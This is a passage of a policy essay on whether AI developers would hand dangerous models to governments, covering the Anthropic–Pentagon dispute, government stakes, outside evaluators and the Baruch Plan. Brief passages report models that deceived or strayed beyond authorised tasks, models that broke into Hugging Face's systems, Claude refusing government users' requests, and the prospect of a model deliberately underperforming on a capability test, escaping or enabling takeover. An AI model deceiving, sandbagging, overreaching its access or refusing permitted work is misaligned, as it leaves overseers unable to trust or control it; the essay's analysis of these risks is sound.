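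Such an agreement would require trust, which is scarce. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale only days before it raised the idea of a pause, which led observers to link the proposal to the company's valuation. A foreign developer that sees an American slowdown as marketing is unlikely to match it. A handover to the US government could look even worse, because a rival state might think the US was acquiring a weapon. *Keep The Future Human* argues that a state in that position would have strong reasons to obtain the system or destroy it.

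### What developers say about acting alone

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown at that time, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

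In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safeguards, even if its competitors kept going. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would now pause only if it led the field and faced a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that competition had made the pledge untenable.

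The new condition makes some strategic sense, because a leader that stops delays new capabilities, while a company in second place may delay nothing by stopping. The condition is almost the reverse of OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, under which OpenAI would have stopped competing with a rival that was ahead and helped it instead.

Anthropic said in its June essay that a pause by one company could begin immediately but would achieve much less than a coordinated pause, because it would mainly change which company was in front. Amodei's September plan follows the same reasoning. Anthropic committed alone to only the first step, which gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have but leaves the company in control of its models. The next step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the last requires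 agreement with authoritarian governments.

Companies do accept small setbacks on their own. OpenAI paused its own training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios, and Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks. Both kept their models, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether either company would accept a permanent loss of control.

Anthropic's stock-market filing shows why falling behind its rivals would be costly. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that the company expects its success to depend largely on developing the best frontier intelligence. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that keeping up with rivals depends on AI that improves AI. If Anthropic fell behind, it would still owe its fixed payments for computing. Mills adds that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others,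 bring forward debt repayments and threaten the company's access to computers.

Handing over alone could therefore be worse for Anthropic than the 0 in the payoff table. If bankruptcy made the score −5, the expected loss from its own system would have to exceed 8, instead of 3, for handing over alone to be the better choice. The warnings show that Anthropic treats staying at the front as essential to its business, but they don't show that bankruptcy is likely, because companies have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong in a filing.

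### Whether "others would do it anyway" is an excuse

Critics object that this reasoning could excuse almost anything. The owner of a factory that poisons a river could say that the factory upstream would poison it anyway. Every developer, including the most reckless, can make the same argument, and then nobody accepts responsibility for a danger they are all creating. The AI Daily Brief lists a similar complaint about the July statement, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that Amodei was very concerned about the race but not concerned enough to delay the company's share sale.

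The excuse can also be partly self-fulfilling. If Anthropic hurries to stay ahead of OpenAI, which is close behind and hurrying to catch up, each company gives the other a reason to continue.

A defender of the competition argument can reply that it excuses less than critics fear, because it depends on facts that outsiders can check. A company has to show that a rival would build an equally dangerous system, and how soon. If the rival is a year behind, the excuse doesn't hold for most of that year. Competition also gives a company no good reason to oppose a law that would bind its rivals equally.

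Competition also does not prevent a company from promising to hand over its system if its rivals verifiably do the same. The company would lose little by making this promise if the rivals refused, because it would keep its system too. Anthropic's statement about pausing has this conditional form, but it concerns a pause rather than a handover, and it describes what the company "expects" to do, which is weaker than a commitment.

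Amodei's belief in the power of example is also in tension with the claim that acting alone achieves little. If rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, they might also copy a larger sacrifice. He could answer that rivals copy practices that help them recruit, and that giving away their main product would not help with that. This is plausible, but it means rivals would be unlikely to copy a handover.

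## How developers have acted when governments sought control

In 2026 the US government sought several kinds of power over AI systems. The developers' responses are better evidence of what they would do with a dangerous system than any charter, because they stood to lose something whether they refused or agreed. The most revealing episode is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

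### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

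Anthropic let its military customers use Claude in more ways than its ordinary customers. By January 2026, military customers could use it for offensive cyber operations, analysing foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But their terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself could pick a target and launch the strike.

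In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording, "any lawful use", into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake might be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would protect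 Americans less than it seemed to. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The threats and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it.

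Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth then announced that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

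Hegseth formalized the designation in early March under two laws. Anthropic was the first American company to receive it and was still the only one as of September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the letter, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close". Since the government was still bargaining after it imposed the penalty, it probably wanted the contract more than it feared sabotage.

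Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". A company can lose business to a rival if it alone refuses a government's terms, much as it does if it alone hands over its system. Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

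### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to designations under one of them go directly to an appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the designation under one of the laws, along with Hegseth's order to military contractors, and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban.

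The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supported regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

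The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, or subvert, a national security system. The law before the Washington court concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage, subvert or otherwise manipulate such a system, so it covers an American company with no hostile intent much more easily.

The judges also saw the facts differently. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were contractual promises that the company had no technical means to enforce. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it to do. By August the government had stopped relying on its earlier claim that the company had a back door.

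Katsas put more weight on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Government lawyers had repeatedly told Lin about one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. Katsas's opinion called the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations "deeply sobering", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

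He had also said at the hearing that it hardly mattered which model the Pentagon was using, because the Pentagon would need a very different one within three months. This is relevant to a handover because whoever trains the next model decides what that model will refuse to do. The Pentagon therefore still depended on Anthropic, even though it already had a copy of Claude that the company could not alter.

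For now, both rulings stand. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic.

Neither case is over. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was still open in October. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed that case as continuing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, the legal writer Samuel Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

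### Whether Anthropic refused public control

Hegseth's description of a company that would not submit to public authority has some merit. Elected officials and their appointees decide what the US military does, and Anthropic wanted to keep a say over two military uses even where those officials considered them lawful. Thayer (2026) speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position in the case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

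Michael made a more specific complaint in a March 2026 statement for the lawsuit. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. If he is right, the company would sometimes have been approving individual operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

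Most of the evidence suggests that Anthropic refused two particular uses. It gave up its other restrictions and offered to let a competitor replace it. When one of its executives questioned Claude's role in a military operation, Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Anthropic's refusal left the government free to do those tasks another way, and the Pentagon had another supplier within hours.

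The Pentagon was also asking for much less than a handover. Unrestricted use would have let it decide how it used Claude, which is one part of operational control. Anthropic would still have decided what to train, whom else to serve and when to withdraw a model. Its refusal therefore doesn't directly show how it would respond to a request for those powers.

Even so, the refusal makes an unconditional handover by Anthropic look less likely. A public body with full control of Claude would set the terms of use and could drop both restrictions at any time. Anthropic risked a great deal to keep them. It told Lin that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they took effect, and the government did not dispute this. Anthropic would probably ask for similar limits before giving up control of a more powerful model. A government that had rejected such limits when Anthropic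 was its supplier would have little reason to accept them once Anthropic no longer owned the model.

The refusal is also some evidence against the view that companies simply do what is most profitable, since accepting the Pentagon's terms would have been commercially safer. But refusing may have hurt Anthropic's business less than the company feared. Lin's injunction protected most of that business, and government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Customers and recruits may also have admired the refusal.

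The Washington court's ruling will make later concessions harder to interpret. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If so, a developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms may be acting out of fear. Congress could remove some of that pressure. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that in July a defence bill contained language that would stop officials from labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

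### Offers of shares

President Trump proposed government stakes in AI companies in June 2026, and in July the press reported that OpenAI had offered a 5% stake. As far as public reports show, no shares have been transferred.

A government with non-voting shares would receive dividends and gain if the share price rose, but it could not elect a director or stop a training run.

Voting rights would add little to a 5% stake. Suppose OpenAI issued the government new voting shares equal to 5% of the enlarged total, and its other owners still held shares in the proportions of October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation would still appoint every director. Removing a director takes two-thirds of the votes, and Microsoft, the staff and the other investors would together hold about 70%. If they all agreed, they could remove a director without the government, while the government would need the support of most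 of them to remove one.

The government would have even less influence at Anthropic because, with the founders' special share, 5% of the ordinary voting shares would carry only about 2.5% of the general vote.

Owning shares might help officials in less formal ways, for example by giving them a reason to meet the company's managers regularly. But managers already listen to a government that can block their exports or cancel their contracts, which it can do without owning shares.

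OpenAI offered a 5% stake but not a binding veto. Shareholders would bear the cost of the stake, while the managers who made the offer would still make every decision they make now. A binding veto would have taken some power from those managers. The offer is therefore evidence that OpenAI will give up money under political pressure, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would give up control.

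### What Altman and Amodei say

Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that nationalization was unlikely, but said it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project. In saying so, he conceded a large part of the case for public control. But he was giving an opinion about the best arrangement, which he didn't expect to happen, so the remark doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. He has since published principles that favour spreading the technology widely, which is hard to combine with a single government project.

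Amodei has been more openly uneasy about his own position. In November 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. He prefers joint governance, in which companies build the systems and public bodies can check them, to a state takeover of the companies. Anthropic has proposed one such check, a law that would let the government block unsafe models.

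He also distrusts concentrated power in governments, including democratic ones. In a January 2026 essay described in Lin's order, he called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Someone who fears both an unaccountable company and an unchecked state has good reason to accept a public veto, which divides power between them, but would hesitate over a full handover, which would move all of it to the state.

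Supporting joint governance is also convenient for a chief executive, because his company would keep its business. Amodei's unease would be more persuasive if Anthropic accepted a binding public decision that it thought wrong and was free to resist. The closest case so far is the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic could not lawfully refuse.

### Models held back by their makers

Developers have shown more restraint when the decision was theirs. According to Lin's order, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, while the two sides were fighting in court, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. News outlets reported around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

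Anthropic gave the government early access to its most dangerous model within weeks of refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits. The two decisions are consistent if the company is willing to share what it knows and what its models can do, but wants to keep a say in how people use them.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it did so because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

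No official forced OpenAI to do this, so the decision is evidence that safety can outweigh a planned launch. But OpenAI gave up little, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and customers waited only weeks for something new. A model that deceives its users may also be a poor product, which a company might shelve to protect its reputation.

In both cases the developer chose what to withhold, from whom and for how long. Officials gained access to Mythos Preview, but shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was an internal decision that gave them nothing, so it does not belong on the scale of transfers.

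### Outside evaluators and early warnings

In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

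Outside evaluators reduce a company's secrecy, because an evaluator who sees something alarming can tell the public and the company cannot easily suppress the report. But METR and the other evaluators are private organisations that depend on the companies' agreement, so this arrangement is weaker than inspection by a public body, let alone public control. It could make a later handover easier by giving officials evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

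Anthropic and OpenAI went directly to the government in the case that looks most like the discovery of a dangerous system. On 5 December they announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the US government first. They named no algorithms, are withholding their methods, and said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

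The early warning gave officials time to prepare before criminals and foreign governments knew where to look. It also served the companies' interests, because they rely on encryption themselves, and both brought forward their own move to newer standards. They gave up little by telling the government, except the credit for publishing quickly. They still hold the models that found the weaknesses and might find others.

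The table places the year's events on the scale of transfers.

| Event in 2026 | What the government gained | Place on the scale | Could the company safely refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses | Nothing from Anthropic | Part of operational control, had Anthropic agreed | No |
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An 18-day halt to foreign access | Veto, for a limited time | No |
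| OpenAI's offer of 5% | Nothing so far | Share of profits | In part |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Briefings and use of the model | Access | Yes |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing | None | Yes |
| Evaluators inside both companies | Whatever the evaluators publish | Less than public inspection | Yes |
| Warning about cryptography | Early knowledge of the weaknesses | Access to findings, but not to the models | Yes |

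Where a company could safely refuse, the government gained information, the use of a model or nothing. It gained the power to stop something in only one case, by giving an order. Seven events in one year, most involving the same two companies, cannot establish a rule, but they fit the pattern of the British telegraph companies, which offered concessions that left them in charge of the business.

### Who controls the models that nobody else can use

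A model withheld for safety reasons remains under the developer's control rather than the public's. The developer gives up sales but can still use the model to write software or train a successor. A company that expects most of its future advantage to come from AI that improves AI may therefore lose little by keeping the model to itself.

Mills reported for Axios in November that employees doubted their strongest models were safe to release and were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These concerns weigh heavily against the year's more encouraging steps. An internal-only policy would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escaped or was stolen, and it would leave a few companies as the only users of the world's most capable systems.

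OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back. In these answers, both companies addressed the pace of their own work but not who should decide it. If developers stop releasing their strongest models, officials with no right to inspect them will learn what the models can do only when a company chooses to tell them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December.

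## Whether a government should receive such a system, and on what terms

A company may refuse to hand over a dangerous system because it distrusts the government that would receive it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about such distrust. A company that wants to keep its business anyway can use distrust as a convenient reason to refuse, but the distrust can still be justified. Public control benefits the public only if the government is competent to run the system and somebody can stop the government when it does wrong.

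The strongest argument for the state's competence is about security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government help. But a government can provide that help without owning the model. The paper also warns that a careless or insecure government project could damage national security more than leaving AI to companies would.

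The Manhattan Project shows how little control the public may have over something it owns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed. Harry Truman, the vice president, did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died. A government AI project with military uses would probably be secret too, and voters who don't know about a programme cannot punish officials for it.

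### Public ownership, by confiscation or after a crash

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman does not claim to know whether such forecasts are sincere or a way of inflating share prices. He argues that the people making them are unfit to control the technology in both cases, since they are either building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

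Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic has drafted. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product does not excuse harm below it. But he has a point that Anthropic is helping to choose the threshold at which the public can overrule the company.

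After some readers read the column as a bailout proposal, Ackerman said he wanted the owners to get nothing. One reader had pointed out that France paid industry huge sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman rejects that model because he sees control of AI as "a sovereignty question", and he suggests using the Defense Production Act. The Act no longer lets a president requisition property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so his plan would face serious legal obstacles.

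A deeper problem is that a seizure under the Defense Production Act would give the technology to the president, who directs what Ackerman calls the Security State, even though Ackerman objects that AI is becoming embedded in that state. He could reply that voters can remove a president but not a company's founders. That is an advantage as long as the president does not use the system to stay in power.

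Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders propose a gentler approach in their essay on Schneier on Security. If financial markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would take them over and split them. National laboratories under congressional oversight would design the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water and electricity. Congress already manages $200 billion of research and development, and Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. The split would also prevent the people who designed a model from controlling all the computers that ran it, an advantage the essay does not mention.

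The plan, however, would start when a company failed financially, and a dangerous system is more likely to come from a thriving one. Anthropic's successful share sale shows that investors have not rejected it. Schneier and Sanders are not mainly worried about dangerous systems, and call the goal of supplanting people with AGI fanciful. They would also bring salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave. That might be acceptable for a laboratory that makes useful public software, but a laboratory that had to contain a system only a few hundred people understood would need to keep them.

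### The case against any government ownership

Adam Thierer, writing for R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both full government takeovers of AI companies and small government stakes in them. He argues that if the government owns part of an AI company, officials will decide which firms and ideas succeed, and companies will then compete for political favour. One of his examples is the economist Alfred Kahn, who in the late 1970s ran the federal agency that set airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the agency was so committed to protecting the airlines that the best remedy was to abolish it, and he helped Congress do so.

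Kahn's experience applies to dangerous systems as well as to prices. A government that both owned the leading AI developer and regulated its safety would embarrass itself whenever it found a fault. Thierer adds that ownership tempts officials to interfere for reasons unrelated to safety. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With a similar stake in an AI company, officials could press it to change its models' answers about politics.

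Yet one of Thierer's own examples suggests that private ownership offers limited protection. He describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The government could threaten the broadcasters without owning them because they needed its permission to operate. Similarly, it could stop Anthropic from serving foreign users in June 2026 without owning any of the company.

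Thierer also relies on trial and error by companies, which works when a failure loses investors money and inconveniences customers, but works badly if one failure could disable a country's hospitals. He would address safety concerns through generally applicable regulation, but he also opposes licensing and extensive reviews before release, which are the main ways of catching such a failure in advance. His strong argument against public ownership of AI companies for their profits is therefore much weaker when applied to public control of one dangerous model.

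### Companies that anyone can own

Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, would keep AI development in one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate them and could ban a product or halt development until a company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

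Bostrom suggests several ways to ensure that promise is kept. Governments could write it into laws or treaties. Companies could place intellectual property in overseas holding companies and spread data centres across several countries. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to data centres in the United States, and those data centres would stop working unless enough of the governments kept sending approval. He also expects wealthy and powerful shareholders to defend the companies to protect their own money.

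Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalization, because the United States has only about 4.2% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. A US national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal share in it, because everyone else would have none. He estimates a lower score, between 0.90 and 0.92, for ownership of the world's shares.

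The comparison is more convincing for profits than for power. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic's shares, but its founders and trustees still control the company. Bostrom's example also includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. Global investors might therefore share the profits of AI while a few people kept control.

The protections against seizure would also hinder a government with a good reason to act. Suppose a model is about to escape, and copies are stored in four countries and controlled by several holding companies. The host government would struggle to secure them all, and thieves would have four places to attack. Bostrom can answer that the host government could still order the company to stop. His model therefore allows a public veto but is designed to prevent a full handover.

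The open global investment model also requires investors to believe a promise that a later government might break. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, questions whether even the United States could make such a promise credible. Bostrom replies that strong demand for US bonds shows that investors still trust the country to honour its financial commitments. But bonds are a poor guide, because a government has far more reason to seize a technology that could decide a war than to default on a routine debt. The summary also reports the researcher Wei Dai's objection that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish people financially for following the incentives of their time, but he would accept higher taxes on their gains.

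### Who could restrain the state

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research group Forethought, considers what happens if the first AGI quickly leads to systems far beyond human ability. Whoever controlled those systems might automate the economy, build an army and disarm every rival. The AGI project would in effect become a world government unless somebody stopped it early. Forethought describes the paper as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

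A company is less likely than a state to reach that position. Its government already has an army and police, can monitor the company, and can take control by force if the company becomes too powerful. No domestic authority has the same power over a government project. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but those are far more dangerous than sending in inspectors.

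This is a strong reason to leave AGI with a company that the state can supervise, at least while the state is clearly stronger. However, the state's last resort is to take the company over, which would create a government project that nobody could easily restrain. The argument therefore supports having a state that can step in but rarely has to. It also depends on officials noticing the danger in time, which is doubtful if the most powerful models never leave the company.

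Forethought nevertheless thinks the risk of a world government makes a government-led project more desirable. A private AGI might obey the chief executive, who could then ignore the board and rule alone. Corporate governance was never designed to control political power, whereas democracies have long experience of doing so. Forethought also expects a government to intervene anyway, so it would be better to plan a project in advance than to set one up in haste. It prefers a coalition of democracies as the recipient, because the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian.

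Two other Forethought papers are just as uncertain. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging Western efforts would be harmful because it would concentrate power. *An international project to develop AGI* judges an international project to be the best feasible option, but without confidence, and raises concerns about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. People who have studied the question thus disagree about whether a single public project would be safer, so a company could refuse a handover in good faith.

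### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the US government faced a similar choice about whether to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had. That March, the State Department's Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should own all the uranium and plutonium and do all the dangerous work. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

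President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations, partly because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch changed the experts' proposal in ways that made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. On 14 June, he told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan. The table is based on *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

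| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would do dangerous nuclear work | An international authority, which would also own the mines | An international authority, with mining and refining left to private companies | Nobody could make bombs; states would keep other nuclear work |
| When the United States would give up its bombs | In phases, once the authority existed | In later stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
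| How violators would be punished | The report relied mainly on international ownership and cooperation | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

The order of steps in the American plan gave the United States what Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden veto. The Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits first, while the Americans still had their bombs and could abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

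In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to end the plan. By then both superpowers were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that removing just one would not have saved it. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected their monopoly to last. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet bomb test, Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, described the gap between Soviet and American industry as an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

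The US government's failure to give up the atomic bomb partly supports the conclusion that a company will never give up its AI. The government had no shareholders to repay, its scientists campaigned for international control, and everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, yet it still insisted on terms that protected its lead. A company has the same reasons to overrate its lead and delay giving up its system, and it also has investors to repay.

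But the two superpowers had no court or police force above them, so if one had cheated, the other could only have threatened war. An American developer and its American rivals are subject to one government, which can inspect them all and enforce a bargain. A company would also hand its system to its own government, whereas the Americans would have shared control with their main adversary. The plan's failure is therefore stronger evidence against an international handover than against a domestic one.

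Hatz describes research that contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty became possible once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. On that reasoning, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on limits for AI until both feel vulnerable to it.

### A trigger that everyone can measure

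Baruch was negotiating after one side had already won the race. AI developers could agree on terms earlier, before they know who will build the first dangerously powerful system, while any of them might still be the one that has to trust a rival. The five terms draw on several published proposals, but none contains all five. The combination, the price formula and the worked numbers are illustrations.

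A measurable trigger for handing over a model would spare a company and a government from arguing about whether it is dangerous enough while it sits on the company's servers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests reporting to the leaders of a government project at regular intervals, whenever developers increase computing power by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list agreed in advance. When the paper appeared in 2025, companies' own testing rules used different factors. OpenAI tested its models at each doubling of effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods), Anthropic at each fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at each sixfold increase.

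Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulators use computing power because they can measure it before training begins, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. But better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power, so the amount used is a poor basis for taking away a company's main asset. It would be better to use computing power to decide when a company must report, and demonstrated abilities to decide when it must hand over control.

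Suppose the trigger is a model completing the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10. The number of attempts matters because a model with a true success rate of 60% would miss that threshold about 17% of the time in a test of 10 attempts, but only about 2% of the time in a test of 100.

Even an accurate test might fail to catch a dangerous system. A company could train a model to fall just below the threshold, or a model could deliberately do badly on the test. The danger might also come from an ability that is not on the list of those tested. A public evaluator would need to run the tests, change them often and have the power to declare an emergency that the list does not cover.

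### A price that rewards neither haste nor secrecy

Agreeing on a price in advance would answer the shareholders' main objection and much of the creditors'. The owners would be bargaining, as Britain's telegraph companies did, while they still held something the government needed. The price might be the company's average market value over a year that ended six months before the trigger, so that rumours of a takeover would not inflate it. The government would also take over the company's computing contracts.

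The price would affect what companies do long before they reach the trigger. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion if it stays below the trigger. If the formula pays $120 billion, the owners gain $20 billion when the company builds a dangerous model, so they have a reason to hurry. If it pays $80 billion, they lose $20 billion, and the managers have a reason to hide the test results.

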